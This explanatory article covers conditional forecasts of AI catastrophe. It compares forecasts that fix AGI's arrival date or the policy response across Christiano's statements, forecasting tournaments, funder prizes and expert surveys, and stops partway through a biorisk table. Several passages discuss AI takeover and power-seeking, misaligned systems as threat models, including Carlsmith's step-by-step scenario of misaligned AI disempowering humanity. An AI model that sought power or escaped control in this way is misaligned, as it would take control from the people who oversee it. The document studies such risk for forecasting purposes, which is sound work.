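# Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe that fix the date of AGI or the policy response

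## What does a conditional forecast of AI catastrophe ask?

A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to an outcome if a stated condition holds. In work on AI risk, the outcome is usually a catastrophe such as human extinction, and the condition usually concerns timing or policy, such as human-level AI arriving by a given year or countries agreeing to slow its development. Survey designers and forecasting organisations ask for conditional forecasts because an overall estimate of the risk mixes several beliefs. Someone who expects disaster may think human-level AI is very dangerous, or may think it is only moderately dangerous but will arrive in two years, when nobody is ready for it.

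Paul Christiano's public estimates illustrate the problem. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2023 he published a list of rough probabilities. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his figures for AI takeover, which total 22%, with 15 points from AI systems that humans build and 7 from systems that those AIs go on to build. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

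In September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the risk at 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three years. He cautioned that he had no model that produced precise or stable figures. By 16 November, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described the one-year risk as closer to 10% than 1%.

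The 22% had no end date, whereas the lower figure of 15% covers only the period to 2029. A person could hold both views at once by expecting most of the danger to come soon, so perhaps only the expected timing has changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes five years in which expert forecasts of human-level AI shifted from mid-century towards the near term. Some of Christiano's own reasons also fit this explanation. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

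Christiano's forecast may not have changed only because of the expected date of AGI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, which is a view about difficulty as much as about speed. His September statement gives "the continued difficulty of alignment" as a reason alongside the recent trajectory of capabilities. Policy also matters, since he thought the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Separating these factors would require his answers to the same conditional questions when he made each forecast, because the headline figure combines them.

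### The terms, and the parts of a question

Many of these questions are conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which researchers define in different ways. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other researchers require cheap AI that can completely replace human labour. The large surveys of AI researchers use a related term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

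The choice of definition can greatly change what a forecast assumes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, asking some about HLMI and others about the point at which machines could take over every occupation. Although the two milestones sound almost the same, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and the automation of all occupations an even chance only by 2116. "Assume AGI by 2050" is therefore a much bolder assumption if AGI means the automation of all occupations than if it means HLMI.

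"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes. Extinction is the narrowest, although a question may still count it as extinction if a few thousand people survive. Wider definitions count the death of a large share of humanity, often a tenth. Takeover, in Christiano's sense as quoted by Wells, means that AI systems "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that people who tried to stop them would fail. This definition doesn't require deaths, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in such a transition.

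Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Patel describes it as making a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost everything) do what people ask in the way they mean it. Alignment difficulty is how hard this is to do. Risk also depends on how much time researchers have and how patient governments are, so a fairly easy alignment problem may do more harm if everybody is in a hurry than a hard one would if researchers had thirty years.

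A person's headline probability is their overall probability of catastrophe, with nothing assumed. A conditional forecast has the form P(outcome | condition), where the bar means "given". It needs a condition, an outcome, a date by which the outcome must happen, and a respondent. For example, Christiano said in Toronto that if AI development continues as rapidly as possible, takeover in the next three years is "something like a coin flip". Here the condition is development at full speed, the outcome is takeover, the outcome date is late 2029, and the respondent is Christiano. He also spoke of "high risk" over the same three years without stating a condition, so that is a headline statement. He hoped the true probability was below a coin flip because he hoped governments would slow development.

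Published lists of such estimates tend to leave out one part or another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known people that range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that they rest on different definitions of doom and different assumptions about AI development, alignment difficulty and institutions. It lists Christiano at 46%, his 2023 probability that humanity would permanently ruin its future within a decade of building powerful AI, whether through a takeover or in any other way. That is more than double the 22% he gave for takeover alone. The list places the 46% near Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, as if the two men had answered the same question.

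It matters who answers, because groups differ in what they know. AI researchers understand the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, may have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accuracy, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. There is little evidence on whether that accuracy carries over to technical subjects or to events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, argued over them in teams and revised them.

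### How the conditional answers add up to a headline

The law of total probability connects a conditional forecast to a headline. It states that the headline probability must equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. With a single condition, AGI by 2035, the formula is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | AGI by 2035) × P(AGI by 2035) + P(catastrophe | no AGI by 2035) × P(no AGI by 2035)

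Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% if it does and 5% if AGI arrives later or never. The forecaster's overall risk estimate is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%.

A year later, this forecaster could arrive at the same headline of 18.5% in different ways. They could raise the chance of AGI by 2035 from 50% to 90% and leave both risks unchanged, having learned something about the speed of progress. Or they could leave the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% and raise the risk from early AGI from 20% to 32%, having learned something about the danger of that progress or how badly people are likely to handle it.

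Christiano's November figures allow a rough calculation in the other direction. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of takeover in that year was around 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the whole 10% comes from the one-third of cases in which superintelligence arrives, so the risk in those cases is about 30%. Christiano did not state this figure himself. It would be higher if he expects some slowing, since the 10% already allows for that and the one-third does not. It would be lower if weaker systems could also take over. Still, the 30% is a better measure of how controllable he thinks superintelligence is than either figure he gave, even if it leaves out takeovers after that year.

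A second condition splits each case again. Let the policy condition be an international agreement to slow AI development. There are then four combinations of date and policy, and the headline is the sum over all four of

P(date) × P(policy | date) × P(catastrophe | date and policy)

The middle term is the chance of a slowdown given the date, because the two may well be correlated. Governments have less time to negotiate if AGI comes early, and an agreement might delay AGI past 2035. The invented numbers below fill in the earlier example, with a slowdown in a quarter of the cases where AGI comes by 2035 and in half of the cases where it doesn't.

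| AGI by 2035 | Slowdown | Chance of the combination | Risk of catastrophe | Points added to the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12.5% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | 37.5% | 24% | 9.0 |
| No | Yes | 25% | 2% | 0.5 |
| No | No | 25% | 8% | 2.0 |

The total is still 12.5%, but most of it now comes from one row. A person with these beliefs is mainly worried about early AGI without a slowdown, and a reader could not have told that from either the total or the 20% for early AGI.

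### Fixing a policy, assuming AGI, fixing a date

The questions that people have actually put to forecasters mostly hold one thing fixed and leave the rest to the respondent.

Some conditional forecasts fix a policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this sort to governments, arguing that an official who is told only that some event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. Christiano's coin flip is a forecast of this kind, and so is his remark to Patel that the one-year risk is significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions.

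A policy condition can also be easy to miss in a question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question but added "unimpeded" in brackets, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The added word makes the question conditional, so it is a mistake to compare the two means as if both were headline figures. Other differences could also explain part of the gap, since the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

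A question that fixes only the policy leaves the date of AGI open. In the table above, the risk is 17.6% without a slowdown and 4% with one. The slowdown doesn't cause all of that difference, because AGI does not arrive by 2035 in two-thirds of the cases with a slowdown but in only two-fifths of those without. Learning that a slowdown has happened therefore lowers the estimated risk by more than causing one would.

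Surveys of AI researchers have often used a weaker assumption, that AGI will exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already asked experts when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would come and what risks they saw in it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the full wording of the standard question, which researchers answered in 2016 and again in 2019. Respondents are told to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist" and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of their respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

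This wording lets people who doubt that AGI is possible answer on the same footing as everyone else. Answers still depend on beliefs about dates, because each respondent averages over the years in which they expect AGI to come. For example, two researchers might agree that AGI before 2035 would carry a 20% risk and later AGI a 5% risk. If one thinks that AGI, supposing it comes at all, has an 80% chance of coming before 2035, that researcher's answer is 17%. If the other puts the chance at 20%, the answer is 8%. Their answers differ by more than a factor of two even though they agree about the danger at any given date.

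To separate doubts about when AGI will arrive from doubts about its danger, a question has to fix the date. In a follow-up survey to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute told participants to assume that AGI "has arisen by 2070" and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. This sets only a latest year for AGI, and each respondent still has to imagine what governments would do in such a world. But it helps clarify the views of people whose unconditional forecasts would be hard to interpret. For example, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is sceptical that AGI will arrive soon, mainly because he doubts that machines can keep improving themselves without human ideas. If he gave a low unconditional probability of catastrophe, it could rest on that doubt alone. He would have to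 assume AGI by 2070 for his forecast to show whether he also thinks AGI would be safe.

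## What do forecasters say if AGI arrives by a given year?

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave headline probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 without being asked to assume AGI. The conditional questions came in a follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports answers from 78 superforecasters and 23 domain experts (the tournament's AI specialists). The survey counted AGI as having arrived if cheap AI systems were "fully substitutable for human labor", or if AI had transformed the world about as profoundly as such systems would. A parallel set of questions assumed transformative AI (TAI) by 2070, defined as any scenario in which a year's global output exceeds the previous peak by more than 15%.

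| Median answer | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Headline risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

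The headline figures in the table cover only people who also took the survey. The medians for all the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts were a little higher, at 0.38% and 3%.

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate and tripled the experts'. Doubt about the date had therefore lowered both groups' unconditional estimates, the superforecasters' more than the experts'. But it explains only a small part of the disagreement between the groups. The experts' unconditional estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', and with AGI assumed it was still six times as high.

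The written arguments from the tournament help explain why. Hadshar identifies two main disputes in the teams' summaries: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it could plausibly kill everybody. Assuming that AGI arrives by a given year settles only the first. Forecasters with low estimates argued that the logistics of extinction would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people in remote places. Those with high estimates pointed to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. A superforecaster who found the logistics implausible could accept AGI by 2070 and still answer 1%.

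Moving the end date from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' answer but raised the experts' by only one point. Taken at face value, these answers mean the superforecasters thought two-thirds of the danger from AGI would come after 2100, while the experts expected most of it within a few decades of AGI's arrival. By 2200 the experts' figure is little more than double the superforecasters'. The two groups may therefore disagree partly about how long extinction would take, and not only about whether AGI would cause it, although 23 experts are too few to be sure.

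The headline and conditional forecasts were also collected differently. Tournament participants discussed their forecasts in teams for months. They could win prizes for good written explanations and, on the long-run questions, earn a reward for predicting what other participants would say. Hadshar explains in a companion post on AI timelines that the follow-up survey involved no discussion and offered no reward for accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the survey was running and a month after the tournament forecasts closed. Some of the rise from 0.225% to 1% could reflect less deliberation or newer information.

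The difference in wording is a bigger problem. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The survey told people to assume AGI and asked for the probability of human extinction, without naming a cause. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of AI risk, and many respondents probably read the question that way. But the superforecasters' median in the tournament for extinction by 2100 from all causes was also 1%. A superforecaster who took the survey question literally could have given the same answer to it and to the tournament's all-causes question without believing that AGI made any difference.

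The TAI answers deserve even less weight. The experts gave TAI a 15% chance by 2070, but when the same survey asked whether growth would pass the same threshold by 2100, their median was 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because the chance that an event has happened cannot fall as the deadline gets later. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The experts' extinction estimate was also only half as high given TAI as given AGI, even though they thought TAI was less likely. The definition of TAI doesn't mention AI, so perhaps they pictured an economy growing by 15% a year with people still running it.

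### What the survey implies for a world without AGI by 2070

The survey did not ask about extinction if AGI fails to arrive by 2070. The law of total probability gives an estimate from the other answers, with r as the missing figure:

Superforecasters: 0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r, so r is about 0.11%

Domain experts: 2% = 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × r, so r is 1%

On these numbers, superforecasters consider extinction about nine times as likely if AGI arrives by 2070 as if it doesn't, and experts consider it about six times as likely. These ratios are larger than the increases over the headline forecasts because those forecasts already include some worlds with AGI. In both groups, worlds in which AGI arrives by 2070 account for 60% or slightly less of the headline risk.

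The remainder covers both worlds without AGI and worlds where AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100. The tournament asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a median chance of about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. People with those expectations would put much of the chance of AGI arriving, and of any danger it brings, after 2070.

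The law of total probability applies to each person's answers but not necessarily to a group's medians, because the person in the middle on one question may be at the extreme on another. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 0.11% and 1% as anyone's actual beliefs. The invented example below shows how misleading the result can be. Its three forecasters all believe there is no risk without AGI.

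| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Risk given AGI | Risk without AGI | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 60% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Median | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.3% |

Putting the group's median chance of AGI, median risk given AGI and median headline risk into the formula gives an implied risk without AGI of 0.125%, a figure nobody in the group believes. It is slightly higher than the figure for the real superforecasters.

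The implied risk without AGI also depends on the chance of AGI. If the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 had been 22.5% instead of 13%, their implied risk without AGI would have been zero. An error of that size is quite possible, since under a different definition of AGI the median was about 21% for a date twenty years earlier. The experts' implied risk would reach zero if the chance of AGI were one in three. The same calculation for TAI gives 0.19% for superforecasters and 1.8% for experts. These figures are close to their headline forecasts because both groups thought the rapid growth that defines TAI was unlikely by 2070.

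### Why two funders separated the danger from the date

The survey's definition of AGI closely matches one published in September 2022 by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for written work that changed the fund's beliefs about AI. One of those beliefs was Beckstead's estimate of a 15% chance that, if AGI came by 2070, humanity would go extinct or "drastically curtail its future potential" through losing control of AGI. The fund separately forecast a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100.

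The prize was $500,000 for an essay that moved the 15% conditional forecast down to 7% or up to 35%, and the full $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. The question about 2043 had separate thresholds of 10% and 45% for the smaller prize. An essay showing that computer hardware was about to stop improving could therefore win on the date question without changing the 15% forecast.

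Separating the date of AGI from its danger makes sense given what the fund wanted to learn. Beckstead wrote that its interest in AI rested on difficult judgment calls that others had not scrutinised enough, and that better answers would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If AGI were very distant, the whole field would become less urgent. If AGI were near but easy to control, the fund would have less reason to pay for research on control, but it would still have to consider its other listed worry, that a small group might use advanced AI to seize lasting power.

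The 15% was Beckstead's own figure. He said the fund's published probabilities were fair betting odds, not the output of a detailed model, and did not necessarily represent the rest of the team. He based the conditional forecast partly on a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which estimated the risk by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. The date in the question may have come from that report.

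FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead warned entrants that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 for six winners. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, kept the same division, so entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or, if AGI came by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) through loss of control.

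In an essay that won one of the contest's $50,000 first prizes, Basil Halperin and two co-authors argued that financial markets were not pricing in powerful AI within thirty years. This is evidence about timing, and it applies to both safe and dangerous AI. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, calling the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament's superforecasters doubted that AGI would come soon and gave a low risk of extinction even when they assumed it.

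### Two groups of skilled forecasters

The Future Fund's parent charity also asked Samotsvety, a forecasting group, for its views. The group grew out of a successful team on a public forecasting platform and later recruited people with strong records elsewhere, including some superforecasters. In September 2022, eleven members estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI would be developed by 2070. Their combined estimate was 38%.

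Samotsvety combined the forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% is odds of one to nine and 50% is odds of one to one. The geometric mean of those odds is one to three, or 25%, while a simple average of the two probabilities is 30%. The difference between, say, 1% and 0.1% affects the result more with this method than with a simple average.

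Individual forecasts of the chance of catastrophe, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, ran from 4% to 98%. The published summary gives no reasons for the forecasts, because members lacked the time to write them, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Different beliefs about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 can't directly explain it, since everyone was assuming that it would.

Samotsvety acknowledged that recruiting through friends had skewed its membership towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. It therefore reported a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. Their combined answer was 23%, well below 38% but many times higher than the tournament superforecasters' estimates. Knowledge of the arguments may explain part of the remaining difference. Most members had at least read Carlsmith's report,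 which the group discussed section by section over several weeks, and about five had some expertise in AI.

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, ran a longer exercise on the same report. The Future Fund had started the project, and Open Philanthropy took it over with a contract for $231,000. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, reviewed the report and made forecasts on their own. Other superforecasters then joined them on a shared platform, where they could all question one another. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts in May 2023.

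One of the added questions asked forecasters how likely it was, if AGI exists by 2070, that humanity would by 2200 go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed because it had lost control of AGI. The median answer was 6%. The forecasters put the chance that AGI would exist at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

The superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report show that a low estimate of catastrophe need not mean optimism about alignment. They thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, but expected people to cope better with the failures. Carlsmith had broken the risk into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. One step was that building properly aligned systems would prove much harder than building misaligned ones that still looked attractive to use. The superforecasters put this at 58%, against Carlsmith's 40%. They gave the later steps much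 lower probabilities than he did: 25% against 65% that misaligned systems would go on to do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and 5% against 40% that such failures would end with humanity permanently losing power. Their overall estimate for 2070 was 1%, compared with his 5%.

A comparison of Good Judgment's superforecasters with those in the tournament's follow-up survey suggests that the two groups disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. Superforecasters in the follow-up gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, while Good Judgment's gave it 40%. Their forecasts of harm by 2200 given AGI by 2070 were closer, at 3% and 6%, and Good Judgment's question also counted outcomes short of extinction. We would expect roughly this pattern if conditional questions remove doubts about timing. But the groups were made up of different people who answered months apart.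 Each group's headline and conditional answers also need to be consistent with each other, which this comparison doesn't test.

### Forecasts that assume AI advances soon

All of these answers date from 2022 and 2023, and the forecasters did poorly on the questions that have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the level that language models reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and 7.2% to the level they reached on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. Domain experts did somewhat better, with 21.4% and 25%. These errors concern the speed of progress, so they count most directly against the low probabilities given to AGI by 2070. They don't show that the conditional answers were wrong, though people who expected slow progress may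 have pictured a later and more gradual AGI when they were told to assume one.

Expected dates have changed a lot since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a chance of roughly 60% by 2065. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 40% by 2047. The tournament's superforecasters had given 13% by 2070 after ChatGPT came out.

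Part of that change comes from different definitions. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at up to five times the cost of human labour, whereas the 2022 survey's definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human workers. Even so, assuming AGI by 2070 now removes much less uncertainty than it did for respondents in 2022.

Some experts already expected AGI by 2070 without being told to assume it. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, the median answer among researchers drawn from the hundred most cited in AI was 2070. Their survey did tell people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which made early dates easier to accept.

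Surveys that assume AGI by 2030, or by any other near date, are scarce. The closest from 2026 is another wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. It did not use the word AGI in its condition. It asked respondents to suppose either that AI progress by 2030 was rapid, with systems able to equal or beat the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, or that it was slow, with AI no more than a capable assistant. The outcome was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

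| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This design improves on the 2022 survey because the same people answered for both conditions, so readers don't have to infer one answer from a headline figure. Rapid progress raises the forecast risk fivefold by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelvefold by 2030, although the starting figure for 2030 is tiny.

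Assuming that AI would match the best humans by 2030, the median expert placed only a tenth of the century's risk before the end of that year and half of it after 2050. The early share is small partly because of the question, since a scenario that arrives late in the decade leaves little time for a catastrophe by the end of 2030. Even so, the danger in this forecast is much slower than the one Christiano describes, although what he calls a takeover need not kill anyone.

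In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the world's population. The median expert also put the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. Using each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, the Forecasting Research Institute attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Asking about both AI risk and total risk avoids the ambiguity in the 2022 follow-up, which didn't specify which causes of extinction to count.

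Other recent forecasts are conditional on specific AI capabilities rather than general ones. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in biology and biosecurity expected near-term language-model capabilities to increase biological risk. Their answers cover only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so they are limited evidence about AGI as a whole.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

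| Study and date | Respondents | Condition | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament follow-up, November 2022 to February 2023 | 78 superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction by 2100; by 2200 | 1%; 3% |
| Tournament follow-up, same dates | 23 domain experts | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction by 2100; by 2200 | 6%; 7% |
| Future Fund prize, September 2022 | Beckstead alone | AGI by 2070 | Extinction or drastically reduced potential through loss of control, no end date | 15% |
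| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 11 forecasters | AGI by 2070 | Any existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | 38% |
| Good Judgment, May 2023 | Superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | Extinction or drastically reduced potential through loss of control, by 2200 | 6% |
| LEAP, May to June 2026 | AI experts | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050; by 2100 | 5%; 10% |

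For the 2070 condition, the answers range from 1% to 38%. Some of that range comes from differences in the end date and in the outcome being forecast. Moving the end date by a century tripled the follow-up superforecasters' answer. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% headline probability to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over five times their figure for extinction. An outcome such as "drastically reduced potential" is broader than extinction in a different way, and respondents have to decide what counts. Carlsmith was 95% sure that permanent human disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, while the median at Good Judgment was 40%.

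But wording can't explain all of the difference between forecasts. Good Judgment and Samotsvety asked fairly similar questions, and the answers were 6% and 38%. Samotsvety's question also covered catastrophes other than loss of control, such as deliberate misuse, and disasters after 2200. To explain the gap, those additions would have to add several times as much risk as everything in Good Judgment's question. That seems unlikely, because Samotsvety's summary says that its author gave most weight to misaligned takeovers. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered the questions.

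The same problem affects comparisons over time. In 2022, the tournament's domain experts gave a 12% headline probability to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Four years later, LEAP's experts gave 10% to almost the same outcome, even assuming rapid progress. The Institute asked different experts each time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that experts now find AI less dangerous.

The studies are not entirely independent of one another. The Future Fund's definition of AGI appears in three of them, Carlsmith's report informed three, and Open Philanthropy paid for Good Judgment's review and later recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Forecasting Research Institute's research. There is no sign that these links changed anyone's answers, but the repeated choice of 2070 reflects one line of discussion rather than several groups choosing the same date independently. The most useful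 comparisons are within a study, where the same people forecast with and without the condition. Of the studies in the table, only LEAP asked for both forecasts at the same time.

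## What do forecasters say if governments slow AI down, or do not act?

Forecasts that assume AGI by a certain year leave respondents to guess how governments will handle it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) fixed the policy response instead in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of harm over the following five years. The specialists answered once assuming that nobody takes further precautions, and once assuming that governments and companies make a reasonable effort.

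The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and, between rounds, sees anonymous summaries of everyone's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI risk. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risk.

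A catastrophe in this study can be far smaller than the ones in the tournament or the LEAP survey. More than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count. Some harms count even if nobody dies, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

| Source of harm | Experts in the field | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations | Fall as a share of the starting figure |
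|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The catastrophe percentages are averages across experts. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems become able to do things like deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others, and "competitive dynamics" covers races that push developers to release unsafe systems. These categories overlap, so adding the rows together would count some harms more than once.

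Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures for AI catastrophes by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, although those questions required something like 800 million deaths. They also acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, may have volunteered because they were worried, and rated only the risks they work on. Those biases would raise the answers in both scenarios, so the differences between scenarios are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves.

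### Why every risk fell by a similar amount

The chance of catastrophe fell most, in percentage points, for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons, which their data cannot separate. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigations for them may already be under way, or a high figure may simply have more room to fall. For example, measures that halved every risk would cut a 20% risk by ten points but an 8% risk by only four.

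Dividing each fall by its starting figure allows for this, at least if mitigations reduce each risk roughly in proportion to its size. Most of the risks in the table then fall by between about two-fifths and a half. The exception is competitive dynamics, which falls by 58%. Part of that fall may come from the scenario itself, because if rival companies and governments are all trying to address AI risk, the race between them is already less reckless before any particular measure takes effect.

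Average severity on the five-level scale also fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. This is surprising, because the remedies for fraud, data-centre pollution and misaligned AI have little in common. If experts had considered the measures available for each risk, we might expect some scores to fall much more than others. Many experts may instead have lowered every score by about the same amount to allow for people trying harder.

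Averaging could produce the same pattern. Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario short because they feared a detail such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured a licensing system and another a few voluntary tests, and averaging dozens of such answers would hide the differences. An expert on misalignment commented that current measures would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount", yet the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by almost half.

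The experts were not asked how likely either scenario was, so the study gives no overall probability of catastrophe. If the two scenarios were equally likely and were the only possibilities, the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be just under 17%. But governments could also go well beyond pragmatic measures, and the experts gave no forecast for a pause or a treaty.

### Specific safeguards against biological attacks

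Respondents have to assume less if the question names the policy measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this for one type of catastrophe. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

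| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (headline forecast) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
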